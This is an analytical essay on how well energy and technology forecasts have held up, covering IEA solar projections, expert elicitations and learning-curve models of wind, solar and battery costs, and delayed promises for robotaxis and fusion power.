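The IEA's defence is that the Outlook contains several scenarios, "none of which is a forecast" (*World Energy Outlook 2025*). A scenario describes what would follow if governments kept to certain policies, so it hasn't failed if they adopt stronger ones and solar grows faster. This defence has some merit, because a single law can change expected growth a great deal. When the United States extended a solar tax credit at the end of 2020, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie raised its solar forecast for 2021 to 2024 by 17%, or 17.7 GW.

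The scenario defence doesn't cover the IEA's bad forecast for 2020, which came from its separate series of reports on renewable energy. Those reports do contain forecasts, and the IEA described the 2017 report as its latest "analysis and forecast".

A longer forecast was also too low. In December 2022 the IEA expected solar capacity to almost triple between 2022 and 2027, growing by 1.5 terawatts (TW) to an implied total of 2.3 or 2.4 TW by the end of 2027. The total had reached about 2.8 TW by the end of 2025, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026). If the 2022 figures were in AC and the 2025 figure is in DC, the comparable total is about 2.4 TW, which still puts solar two years ahead of the forecast. The timing ratio is therefore 0.67 at most.

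The Outlook's climate scenarios are also evidence against the defence. *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (Raimi, Joiner and colleagues, 2026) compares what happened with the IEA's 450 Scenario from 2012, in which governments do enough to keep global warming below 2°C. In that scenario, solar generation grew by 14% a year to reach 2,200 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2035. The world generated 2,100 TWh from solar in 2024 and about 2,800 TWh in 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

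Governments as a whole did much less about the climate than the 450 Scenario assumed, yet solar grew much more than it showed. Weak policy assumptions therefore can't be the only reason the projections were low. Raimi and colleagues blame the cost of solar, which fell much faster than the long-term outlooks projected. Policy assumptions may still explain part of the error, because support for solar in particular, above all in China, may have been stronger than the scenario assumed even though climate policy in general was weaker.

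PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* (2021) points out that commercial forecasters also underestimated solar. In 2019 BloombergNEF forecast 124 to 157 GW of installations for 2021, and the outcome was 174 GW. BloombergNEF has acknowledged that its forecasts were almost always close to the outcome or well below it. Wood Mackenzie was further off. In 2019 it expected annual installations to top out at 120 to 125 GW through 2024, but the world installed more than four times that in 2024.

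In 2018 pv magazine wrote that the IEA either did not understand the solar market or refused to see how it worked. The first explanation is more likely, because Wood Mackenzie's forecast was similarly flat, and companies that sell forecasts to investors have little reason to play down a growing market.

### Has the error shrunk?

The short-range error has.

| Date of IEA forecast | Year forecast | Forecast additions | Actual additions | Actual ÷ forecast |
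|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2020 | 2020 | just over 90 GW | almost 135 GW | 1.5 |
| May 2021 | 2021 | 145 GW | 174 GW | 1.2 |
| October 2025 | 2025 | almost 600 GW | 605 GW | 1.0 |

The last row makes the IEA look more accurate than it was, because a forecast for 2025 is much easier to make in October than in spring. The forecast was also about 10% too low when measured against the 664 GW that the trade body SolarPower Europe counted for 2025 (PV Tech, 2026).

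In October 2025 the IEA also made an unusual cut to its longer forecast. It now expected renewable capacity to grow by 248 GW, or 5%, less from 2025 to 2030 than it had forecast a year earlier, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). Solar made up more than 70% of the cut. The IEA took 140 GW off its solar forecast for the United States, which was ending tax credits early and restricting permits on federal land, and 129 GW off its forecast for China, which was replacing fixed prices with auctions. It raised its forecasts for India and the Middle East. RTÉ's *IEA trims renewables outlook as US policy shifts* (2025) gave the cut as 900 GW, from 5,500 to 4,600 GW, but the older figure also covered growth in 2024.

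The IEA's newest forecast again has annual solar additions staying flat. In November 2026 it forecast 3.6 TW of new solar between 2026 and 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, 2026). That averages 600 GW a year over six years, almost exactly what the world added in 2025. The 2025 Outlook is similar. In its Current Policies Scenario, additions average 540 GW a year to 2035, about the 2024 level, and in its Stated Policies Scenario they reach about 650 GW (TaiyangNews, *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*, 2025).

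The IEA has also become a little less hopeful about when solar will overtake coal. *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030* (Evans and Viisainen, 2024) reports that the 2024 Outlook projected solar would become the world's largest source of electricity by 2033. *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the 2026 edition projects solar will pass coal by 2035, though the two dates may come from different scenarios.

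The case for forecasting flat annual additions is stronger now than it was in 2016. Growth in additions slowed to 12% in 2025. China, which accounts for more than half of the market, installed 50.9 GW in the first four months of 2026, compared with over 315 GW in the whole of 2025 (both AC). In many countries, grid operators now have to switch off solar plants at sunny times because the grid can't use all the power. De l'Epine (2026), who compiles solar statistics for an IEA research programme, thinks the world can't install 1 TW a year until markets in Africa and Latin America develop.

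But if additions keep growing by 12% a year, the world will install about 5.5 TW from 2026 to 2031, and the new forecast will be about a third too low. A reader commenting on pv magazine's report of the 2025 cut expected 8 to 9 TW by 2030, which would require additions to keep growing by about a third every year. That looks too high today, but the same assumption of continued growth would have given better forecasts than the IEA's at almost any time in the previous twenty years. Nobody can check these forecasts yet, so the IEA's long-range error may be as large as ever.

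### Nuclear power, coal, carbon capture and hydrogen

The IEA didn't underestimate every energy source. Its 450 Scenario of 2012 is a good test because the same analysts projected several sources under the same assumptions. The table compares those projections with historical data compiled by Raimi and colleagues, except for the nuclear outcome, which is an approximate figure from standard industry statistics.

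| Source | In the 450 Scenario of 2012 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2,200 TWh by 2035 | 2,100 TWh in 2024 |
| Wind | about 2,400 TWh by 2025 | 2,500 TWh in 2024 |
| Nuclear | more than doubles from 2012 to 2035 | up about 15% by 2024 |
| Coal | falls by about 2% a year | reached a record high in 2024 |

The wind projection was very good. Nuclear output needed to be about 44% higher by 2024 to be on course to double by 2035, but it has grown at about a third of that pace. If coal use had fallen by 2% a year from 2012, it would have been about a fifth lower by 2024. The IEA's defence is much stronger for nuclear and coal than for solar. It designed the scenario to show how the world could meet a climate target, and the world didn't try hard enough.

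But official bodies have also been far too optimistic about nuclear power in ordinary forecasts. In the mid-1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear body, forecast several thousand gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but the world had about 350 GW that year. This overestimate was about as large as any of the IEA's underestimates of solar.

Projections of coal power may also be wrong. Coal power declines by 2050 in every scenario from the eight organisations that Raimi and colleagues compared in 2026, though it has kept rising so far. They ask whether the projections have a "climate optimism bias". The IEA has also changed its projections of American coal power substantially. In its 2015 Outlook, it projected 1,740 TWh for 2035. Within ten years it had cut that figure to 29 TWh, and in 2025 it raised the projection again after the US government changed its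 policies.

Carbon capture, which means trapping carbon dioxide from power stations and factories and storing it underground, has also fallen far short of the IEA's plans. In 2009 the IEA published a roadmap with a target of 100 large projects by 2020, storing about 300 million tonnes a year. By 2020 the world could capture about 40 million tonnes a year, or 13% of the target. Missing a target is easier to excuse than getting a forecast wrong, but the IEA presumably thought this target was achievable.

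Low-emissions hydrogen is at an earlier stage of the same process. The IEA adds up what all announced projects could produce in 2030 if developers built them on time. That total fell from 49 million tonnes a year in its 2024 review to 37 million in its 2025 review because developers cancelled or delayed many projects.

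## How good are experts at putting probabilities on future technology costs?

The IEA attached no probabilities to its solar projections, so we can see that they were too low but not whether the analysts were overconfident. Expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for probability ranges, lets us check for overconfidence. Energy researchers have often used it to estimate future technology costs, and some of the target dates have passed. Many of the ranges were too narrow, and most of the errors were on the pessimistic side, like the IEA's, because costs fell faster than the experts expected.

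### How an expert elicitation works

Researchers start with a quantity that can be measured later, such as the average cost of electricity from new onshore wind farms in 2030, before subsidies and adjusted for inflation. They then choose experts. Many elicitations are long interviews with fewer than 20 people from a mix of employers and technical backgrounds. Online surveys reach more people but leave less room to clear up misunderstandings.

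Before asking for numbers, the researchers brief everyone on the same definitions and data. They also warn the experts about common mistakes such as anchoring, which means staying too close to the first number one sees. For each quantity, the expert then gives three values:

- The 10th percentile is a cost so low that the expert sees only a 10% chance of the true cost being lower.
- The 90th percentile is a cost so high that the expert sees only a 10% chance of the true cost being higher.
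- The 50th percentile is the expert's median.

Interviewers often ask for the extremes first, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles, which enclose an 80% range. They do this because people who start from a best guess tend to add only a small margin on either side. They may also ask the expert to imagine that the cost ended up outside the range and explain how that happened.

The last step is to combine the experts' answers, and the result depends on the method. Suppose one expert gives an 80% range of $20 to $40 and another gives $40 to $60. Averaging the endpoints gives $30 to $50, which is as narrow as either expert's range and ignores their disagreement. Averaging the two probability distributions gives about $23 to $57 if both are bell-shaped. A group can therefore look overconfident or well calibrated depending on how researchers combine its answers. Experts' ranges also vary with their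 employer and with whether they answer in person or online.

### Two surveys of wind experts

*Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (Wiser, Jenni and colleagues, 2016) reports a 2015 survey of 163 wind specialists about levelised cost, the price per megawatt-hour needed to cover the lifetime cost of building, running and financing a project. The median expert thought that onshore wind would cost 24% less in 2030 than in 2014. By 2019 it already cost 28 to 36% less. Experts had expected the 24% fall to take sixteen years, and it took at most five, a timing ratio of no more than 0.31. Offshore costs fell by 28 to 49% over the same five years. Both falls were larger than in the typical expert's low-cost case, which was supposed to have a 10% chance of being too high.

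The experts also underestimated how fast turbines would grow, which they had named as the most important way to cut costs.

| Typical new turbine | 2014 | Expected for 2030 | Actual in 2019 | Share of expected growth achieved by 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore, North America | 1.9 MW | 3.25 MW | 2.5 MW | 44% |
| Onshore, Europe | 2.5 MW | 3.75 MW | 3.1 MW | 48% |
| Offshore, Europe | 3.4 MW | 11 MW | 7.0 MW | 47% |

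Five years is 31% of the time between 2014 and 2030, so turbines grew about one and a half times as fast as the experts had forecast.

Cheaper loans and steel explain some of the fall in costs, and Wiser's team had told the experts to ignore such changes. But correcting for them closes only a small part of the gap for onshore wind, perhaps 5% of the levelised cost. Governments had also begun to award contracts by auction, which may have put more pressure on prices than the experts expected.

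The survey is weaker evidence of overconfidence than its sample of 163 experts suggests. They all missed the same change in the industry, so their misses amount to roughly one error. The survey is better evidence against the worry that people who work in wind power will overstate its prospects, because their forecasts were too pessimistic.

Extending past trends would have been no more accurate. Onshore wind costs had fallen by 10 to 20% with each doubling of global capacity over the long run, but they fell by 35 to 46% per doubling from 2014 to 2019. Offshore costs had risen between 2000 and 2014, so extending that trend would have predicted further increases. The experts correctly expected offshore wind to get cheaper but misjudged how fast.

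In 2020, Wiser, Rand and colleagues repeated the 2015 survey, reporting the results in *Expert Predictions about the Future of Onshore and Offshore Wind Energy* (2021). They invited 645 specialists, and 140 replied. The 2015 survey had given experts a figure for current costs, which may have anchored some answers, so this time each expert had to supply one. The median expert now expected costs to fall between 2019 and 2035 by 27% for onshore wind and 35% for offshore turbines fixed to the seabed. These percentage declines were similar to those forecast in 2015, but they started from much lower costs, so the costs expected for 2050 were about half what experts had predicted five years earlier. The IEA's solar power forecasts followed a similar pattern.

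### Moore's law and Wright's law

Trend extrapolation does without expert opinion and continues a measured rate of change. Gordon Moore of Intel famously predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Forecasters now use the name Moore's law for a more general claim, that the cost of a technology falls exponentially with time:

cost after t years = cost today × e^(μt)

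Here μ is the yearly trend, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. A μ of −0.10 means costs fall by a little under 10% a year.

Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, ties cost to experience instead of time. Each doubling of cumulative output, meaning everything the industry has ever made, cuts the cost by the same share:

cost later = cost today × (cumulative output later ÷ cumulative output today)^(−b)

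The share saved per doubling is called the learning rate and equals 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, the learning rate is 20%.

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives a solar module price of $0.82 per watt in 2013 and a μ, the average yearly change in the logarithm of the price, of −0.10. Under Moore's law, the price twelve years later, in 2025, should be 0.82 × e^(−1.2), or about $0.25 per watt in 2013 dollars.

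To apply Wright's law we also need the output. The world had about 140 GW of solar panels in 2013 and about 2,800 GW in 2025, a twentyfold increase, or 4.3 doublings. A learning rate of 20% predicts a 2025 price of 0.82 × 0.8^4.3, or $0.31, and a rate of 25% predicts $0.24.

Nobody in 2013 knew what output would be in 2025, though. An analyst who followed the IEA's method and assumed the world would keep adding about 40 GW a year would have expected only about 620 GW by 2025, and a price of $0.44 to $0.51. A forecaster who uses Wright's law and underestimates deployment will usually overestimate cost.

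In 2025 Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for roughly $0.10 a watt, or about $0.07 in 2013 dollars. That is less than a third of either law's projection, even when the projection uses actual output. Some of the gap may close, because the manufacturers had built too many factories and many were selling at a loss.

The laws gave similar answers for solar because its output grew roughly exponentially. If cumulative output grows at a steady rate g, Wright's law implies that cost falls at a steady rate of b × g, which is Moore's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond and colleagues, 2017) tested both laws on past data and found that their errors nearly always had the same sign and a similar size. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) had earlier tested six such formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's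 law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind.

### How past errors set the width of the range

A cost forecast is of little use without a range around it, and Farmer and Lafond worked out how wide that range should be. They assumed that each year's change in the logarithm of cost is the average trend plus a random shock, and that each shock has a permanent effect, so a bad year raises the cost in every later year too.

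A forecast made this way can go wrong for two reasons. Shocks pile up over the years being forecast, and the forecaster has estimated the trend from limited data, so the slope is a little off from the start. The formula for the variance of the error includes both:

variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock (0.15 for solar modules), τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes in the data. The τ term comes from the shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from uncertainty about the slope. For a forecast 17 years ahead using 33 past changes, the two terms are 17 and about 9. With only five past changes, the slope term would be about 58, much larger than the shock term.

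Farmer and Lafond then tested the formula on historical costs for 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts, each using only six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead, and compared them with actual costs. The average squared error was about twice what the formula gives, because shocks tend to come in runs. They therefore added a term for these runs and set its size to match the observed errors. For solar modules in 2030, this correction raises the chance of a price at or above the 2013 level from about 1% to about 5%.

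Putting their figures for solar into the corrected formula gives these forecasts from 2013:

| Year | Median price per watt (2013 dollars) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.58 to $0.95 |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.23 to $1.08 |
| 2025 | $0.25 | $0.06 to $0.95 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.03 to $0.82 |

The actual price in 2025 was within the range of 6 to 95 cents, near the bottom. A range that wide isn't much help to someone planning a factory, but it fairly reflects what could be predicted from the past trend.

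Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement, among them nuclear power and crude oil. They judged this from the whole historical record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Their ranges therefore apply to technologies already known to keep improving, which a forecaster doesn't know about a new technology. Even among the remaining 53, costs more than eleven years ahead tended to fall slightly more slowly than the trend implied, though the data for such long forecasts are thin.

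### Experts against the trend models

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared expert and statistical forecasts with actual costs in 2019. They gathered expert forecasts elicited between 2007 and 2016 and found enough data to make the comparison for six technologies: nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two types of electrolyser, a machine that uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. For the statistical forecasts, they ran four methods, each a version of Moore's law or Wright's law, from various starting years in the past.

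The statistical methods predicted 2019 costs better than the experts did. The methods' 90% ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their medians were closer to it for five of the six technologies. The medians matter because a forecaster can get good coverage just by giving wide ranges, as Dan did in the invented example.

For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts from all the methods were higher than the actual cost. The exception was probably nuclear power. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause is that governments brought in climate policies and markets responded, changing the whole energy sector in ways that neither the experts' forecasts nor the historical data reflected.

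*Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, notes that the forecasts looked at most ten years ahead, that some of the experts' ranges did contain the true cost, and that the comparison covers one period and a set of related technologies. It doesn't conclude that models beat experts in general. By the formula for correlated outcomes, six technologies with an average correlation of 0.5 provide less evidence than two independent ones.

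Hindsight may have helped the models too. The experts made real forecasts, whereas Meng and colleagues ran the models years later, when other researchers had already shown that these formulas fit the history of many technologies. Using only old data in each run doesn't remove that advantage. The models can also miss as badly as experts, as they did for wind.

Energy-economy models, which governments use to plan climate policy, did worse than either. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way et al., 2022) collected 2,905 projections from such models of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none was as high as 6%, but costs actually fell 15% a year. Over ten years, 2.6% a year cuts costs by 23% and 15% a year cuts them by 80%. The projections came from a much smaller number of models with similar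 assumptions.

Way and colleagues prefer statistical forecasting methods, which researchers have tested on more than 50 technologies. They forecast the cost of solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers under three scenarios and concluded that replacing fossil fuels quickly would probably save trillions of dollars, even without counting climate benefits. That conclusion assumes that cost trends continue.

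Batteries are a more recent example. A database of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks pointed to battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, according to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025). The market reached that price in 2024. Truck packs may cost more than the average pack, but that can hardly account for a 26-year gap. The same paper uses Wright's law, with a learning rate of 28%, to project a price of $27 in 2050. Falling from $100 to $27 takes about four doublings of cumulative production, which would take only six years at the recent growth rate of 60% a year. The projection therefore makes sense only if growth slows a great deal.

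### Costs that rose or stalled

Experts underestimated the future cost of nuclear power, the opposite of their error on solar. Farmer and Lafond note that American forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. In most countries, nuclear plants became more expensive as the industry built more of them, so fitting Wright's law to their costs gives a negative learning rate. South Korea is an exception.

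Electrolyser costs are harder to forecast. Hydrogen producers expect them to fall as solar costs did, but in the early 2020s the cost of a complete plant rose in Europe and North America, partly because of inflation and because early estimates had left out some of the surrounding equipment and construction. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) shows how much a Wright's law forecast depends on choices that the data can't yet settle. Future output is also very uncertain, because developers had announced 520 GW of projects by 2024 but had made final investment decisions on only 20 GW.

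It is also unclear which production to count. The industry makes two main types, alkaline and proton exchange membrane (PEM), and has installed about 24 GW in total, nearly all of it alkaline. Suppose the total reaches 140 GW, a quarter of it PEM, and the learning rate is 20%. If PEM costs fall with the production of both types, the core of a PEM machine gets 43% cheaper. If they fall only with PEM production, starting from, say, 2 GW, it gets 60% cheaper, because production doubles more times from a smaller base. When both types are counted, raising the learning rate from 15% to 25% increases the cost reduction from 34% to 52%, so the choice of what to count matters about as much as the learning rate.

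Most of the cost of a hydrogen plant comes from pipes, compressors, permits and construction rather than the core machine. Atouife and Jenkins expect at least part of that cost to fall only through local experience, so it would decline more slowly than the price of a factory-made product.

Wind and solar power are no longer getting cheaper quickly. *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025), from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), reports that levelised costs rose slightly in 2024, by 0.6% for solar, 3% for onshore wind and 4% for offshore wind. Building a solar or onshore wind plant had become more than 10% cheaper, but financing costs and other factors outweighed the saving. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the cost of building plants correctly and still been wrong about the cost of electricity. In 2025, solar stayed at $44 per megawatt-hour and wind became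 a little cheaper, according to IRENA's *Renewable power generation costs 2025*. The cost of large batteries kept falling, by close to 30% in the year.

These figures make the wind experts of 2020 look more sensible. They forecast that onshore wind costs would fall by just under 2% a year to 2035, which is much slower than in 2014 to 2019 but may turn out to be about right. However, Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues (2025) compiled projections from 114 studies in *Clean technology cost projections* and wrote that many remain too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries. Most of those projections run to 2030 or later, so it is too early to judge them.

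### Can researchers get better ranges from experts?

In *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (2021), Savage and colleagues proposed a way to make experts less overconfident. They argue that engineers know a technology well but often don't think enough about outside factors such as subsidies, public opinion and the price of rival products. In their procedure, technical specialists make a first forecast, people who study policy and technology adoption comment on it, and the two groups go back and forth until they have revised the forecast ranges.

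The evidence for this idea is a pilot study that tested part of it. Forecasters who received briefing material on economic, political and social factors gave wider ranges than those who received none. Wider ranges are probably better, given how often experts' ranges have missed. In the 2015 wind survey, the experts who proved more accurate had allowed for more uncertainty. But the pilot didn't test whether the wider ranges contained the true value more often, and any briefing that makes people nervous might widen their ranges without making them better informed. There is better evidence that these factors cause errors than that briefing experts on them helps, since Meng and colleagues blame policy and market changes for the errors in 2019.

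Granger Morgan, one of the four authors, has since helped design an elicitation on the chips that may succeed today's silicon technology. NNCTA (2023), a US network that assesses critical technologies, had completed seven interviews for it by June 2023. The questions cover the following decade, so nobody can fully check the answers until the early 2030s.

Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts how complex a technology's components are and how much each one has to be customised, rather than what the technology will cost. They then looked up how fast costs had fallen for past technologies with similar traits. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that 83 to 100% of the projected range overlapped with actual costs for solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat. This is promising because engineers can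 judge a technology's complexity before anyone can observe its future price. But solar and wind are among the best-known cases of falling costs, and researchers already knew their history when they worked out which traits matter. A harder test would be a technology whose costs nobody has seen yet, such as small nuclear reactors or advanced geothermal wells.

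## Why do promised dates for driverless cars, fusion and other large projects slip?

Solar panels and batteries got cheaper faster than most specialists expected, but companies that promised a whole new product by a certain date have mostly been late. Driverless cars are the best-documented example because so many executives gave dates for them. Factories were already making solar panels when experts forecast their cost, but nobody had built a car that could handle everything that happens on a road by itself when executives promised one.

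### What carmakers and Elon Musk promised

In 2012 the Google co-founder Sergey Brin said people could "count on one hand" the years until they would experience driverless cars (Mountain View Voice, 2012). Carmakers made firmer promises a few years later. Ford planned to carry paying passengers in a car with no steering wheel or pedals by 2021 (Durbin, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*, 2016). BMW promised a fully autonomous car for the same year (MIT Technology Review, *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car*). John Zimmer, co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, expected driverless cars to provide most of its rides by 2021 and private car ownership to "all but end" by 2025 (The Conversation). An executive at the Chinese company Baidu said it would be selling driverless cars to consumers by 2020 (Gizmodo, *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?*).

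General Motors (GM) had the earliest date for a large self-driving car service. Jenkins (2017), in *GM Wants to Bring an Uber-Like Self-Driving Car Service to Big Cities*, reported that it would start in several cities in 2019. GM's president said this depended on work continuing at its "current rate of change", according to The Drive's *GM Wants to Launch a Full-Scale Autonomous Ride-Sharing Service in 2019*.

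| Promise | Made | Due | By December 2026 | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin: people can experience driverless cars | 2012 | 2017 | Met in 2020, in Phoenix | 1.6 |
| Baidu: driverless cars on sale in China | 2015 | 2020 | Not met | at least 2.2 |
| Musk: "complete autonomy" for Teslas | 2015 | 2017 | Not met | at least 5.5 |
| Ford: taxis without steering wheels | 2016 | 2021 | Not met | at least 2.0 |
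| BMW: a fully autonomous car | 2016 | 2021 | Not met | at least 2.0 |
| Lyft: most rides driverless | 2016 | 2021 | Not met | at least 2.0 |
| GM: large driverless service in several cities | 2017 | 2019 | Not met | at least 4.5 |
| Musk: over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2019 | 2020 | Not met | at least 7.0 |

The ratios marked "at least" will keep rising until the promises come true, and the median is already at least 2.1. Ford's and GM's promises may never come true. In 2022, McFarland reported for CNN, Ford and Volkswagen shut down Argo AI, which was developing their driverless cars. GM disbanded its Cruise robotaxi unit in December 2024.

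The table makes executives look worse than a random sample would, because journalists collected most of these promises after they had failed. Most of the promises also date from 2015 to 2017, when deep learning had just made computers much better at recognising objects, so their errors probably share a cause. Brin's forecast could be called exactly right on a lenient reading of its wording, because members of the public began riding in Google's cars in 2017, with a safety driver on board.

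Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has repeatedly promised self-driving cars. Of 32 dated predictions he made about them that came due by the end of 2025, 28 failed and three came partly true. One came true in June 2025, when a Tesla drove itself from the factory to its buyer. In 2015 Musk thought full autonomy was two or three years away. Since 2018 he has usually expected it by the end of the current year or the next.

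In April 2019 Musk said Tesla's robotaxis might take "a year and three months". The service opened in Austin in June 2025 with a Tesla employee in every car. Tesla's safety report on its driverless rides starts on 22 January 2026, according to Sina Auto's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026). That is six years and nine months after Musk's statement, so even a small driverless service took 5.4 times as long as he had suggested.

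On 3 December 2026 Musk told shareholders he was 99% confident that Tesla's driverless software would work everywhere on Earth in 2027, according to *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026). If it doesn't, his forecast will have a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1. Based on his record alone, the chance would be closer to 10%, though Tesla now has unsupervised cars on the road, which it didn't when he made most of his earlier promises. But in October, Tesla's target for unsupervised driving in customers' cars was the second quarter of 2027, and only inside its robotaxi zones, according to *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026). Musk also said that availability would depend on regulators, as *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (trend,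 2026) reported, so it will be hard to show that the software doesn't work in countries where the law forbids its use.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in parts of the United States. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June, and averaged 3.9 million a week that spring. Tesla's best week by mid-October was 558,000 miles (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Tesla operates in eight cities in Texas and Florida. Zoox, which Amazon owns, runs smaller services in Las Vegas and San Francisco.

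Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Its cars drove nearly half their miles there between July and September without a passenger. The service is a real business, but it is far smaller than what Lyft and GM described, and its cars still need some help from people.

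### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to grade them every year until 2050. Many readers then thought him very pessimistic. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concludes that the predictions held up well and that he was "a little too optimistic". He also tracks 20 predictions about driverless cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his grading none had come true.

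| Brooks's prediction in 2018 | His date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | not before 2028 | Waymo was in 14 cities by September 2026 |
| A driverless taxi that goes anywhere within part of a city | not before 2032 | Waymo offered something close by 2024 |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | not before 2027 | under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A major city reserves a large area for driverless cars | between 2027 and 2031 | no city has come close |

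Brooks's predicted date for a taxi service that goes anywhere was clearly too late. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like" such a service, eight years earlier than he had predicted. He had allowed at least 14 years and it took about six, a timing ratio of 0.43 at most. He doesn't count this as a miss because remote staff can tell a stuck Waymo what to do, and he puts achievements that rely on such help in a separate category, "hemming and hawing". He also finds Waymo more restrictive than a human driver about where it stops.

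He has a point, because in 2018 "driverless" did mean that the car would manage without people. But he applies the rule unevenly. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, an update from August 2026, he decided to count services with remote staff towards the 50 cities, where the looser rule couldn't hurt him. Under the looser rule, his 2032 prediction has failed. He may also overestimate how much help the cars get. In January he wrote that people believed the cars got help every few miles, but the Californian data Hubbard analysed show 4.9 remote-assistance stops per thousand miles, or about one every 200 miles. That count may leave out help given while the car was still moving.

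The way Brooks words his predictions also favours him. Of his 18 predictions about cars and roads, only one includes a latest date. The others are "no earlier than" some year or "not in my lifetime", so they can't be marked wrong for being too optimistic. He now calls his prediction of people on Mars no earlier than 2032 wildly optimistic, yet he expects to mark it as "not wrong". His record is good evidence that the companies' dates were too early, but much weaker evidence that his own were accurate. He has done less well on predictions with a latest date, which are a better test. He correctly expected a "next big thing" in AI between 2023 and 2027, but wrongly expected space companies to be flying tourists more than once a week by 2026.

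### Fusion power

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. Scientists have been predicting fusion power plants for about seventy years, but none has sold electricity yet.

| Forecast | Made | Due | By December 2026 | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homi Bhabha, physicist: a way to control fusion energy | 1955 | 1975 | First energy gain in a laboratory, 2022 | 3.4 |
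| US Congress: a demonstration plant | 1980 | about 2000 | Not built | at least 2.3 |
| ITER, the international test reactor: first operation | 2006 | 2016 | Now due in 2034 | at least 2.0 |
| Lockheed Martin: a small prototype reactor | 2014 | 2019 | Not built | at least 2.4 |
| TAE, a private company: fusion on the market | 2019 | 2024 | Not met | at least 1.4 |

In the 2022 experiment, the fuel gave off more energy than the lasers delivered to it, but the lasers drew about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the fuel gave off, so Bhabha's ratio is generous.

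Supporters of fusion often blame the early misses on a lack of money, with some justification. Under a plan US officials drew up in 1976, a demonstration reactor would run by 1990 with the largest budget, by about 2005 with a moderate one, and never at the existing level of spending. Congress set its target of 2000 in law but didn't fund the programme to match. Those dates depended on funding, so they were closer to the IEA's energy scenarios than to forecasts.

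ITER, which seven partners including the European Union, the United States and China are building in southern France, is very late even though it has had the money. The partners first planned to switch it on in 2016, then in 2019, then in 2025. Under the 2024 schedule, research starts in 2034 and operation with the full fuel mixture in 2039. The starting date slipped by 18 years between 2006 and 2024, though the new plan starts with a more complete machine. Even then, ITER won't generate electricity, because it is an experiment.

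Private fusion companies now give much earlier dates. Helion has agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion power from 2028, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans a power plant in Virginia for the early 2030s. Both companies have already missed deadlines for their test machines. Helion had said its machine, Polaris, would produce electricity in 2024, but it only started running at about the end of that year. Commonwealth once expected that by 2025 its test machine would produce more energy than it used, and later moved the date to 2027.

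### Why plans run late

Psychologists call the main cause the planning fallacy, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979. People estimate how long a project will take by imagining its steps, and they ignore how long similar projects took. In the best-known study, published in 1994, Roger Buehler and colleagues asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students expected to need 34 days on average and took 55, a timing ratio of 1.6. Their average estimate for the case in which everything went as badly as possible was 49 days. In later work by the same group, only 45% of students finished a project by the date they had been 99% sure of meeting.

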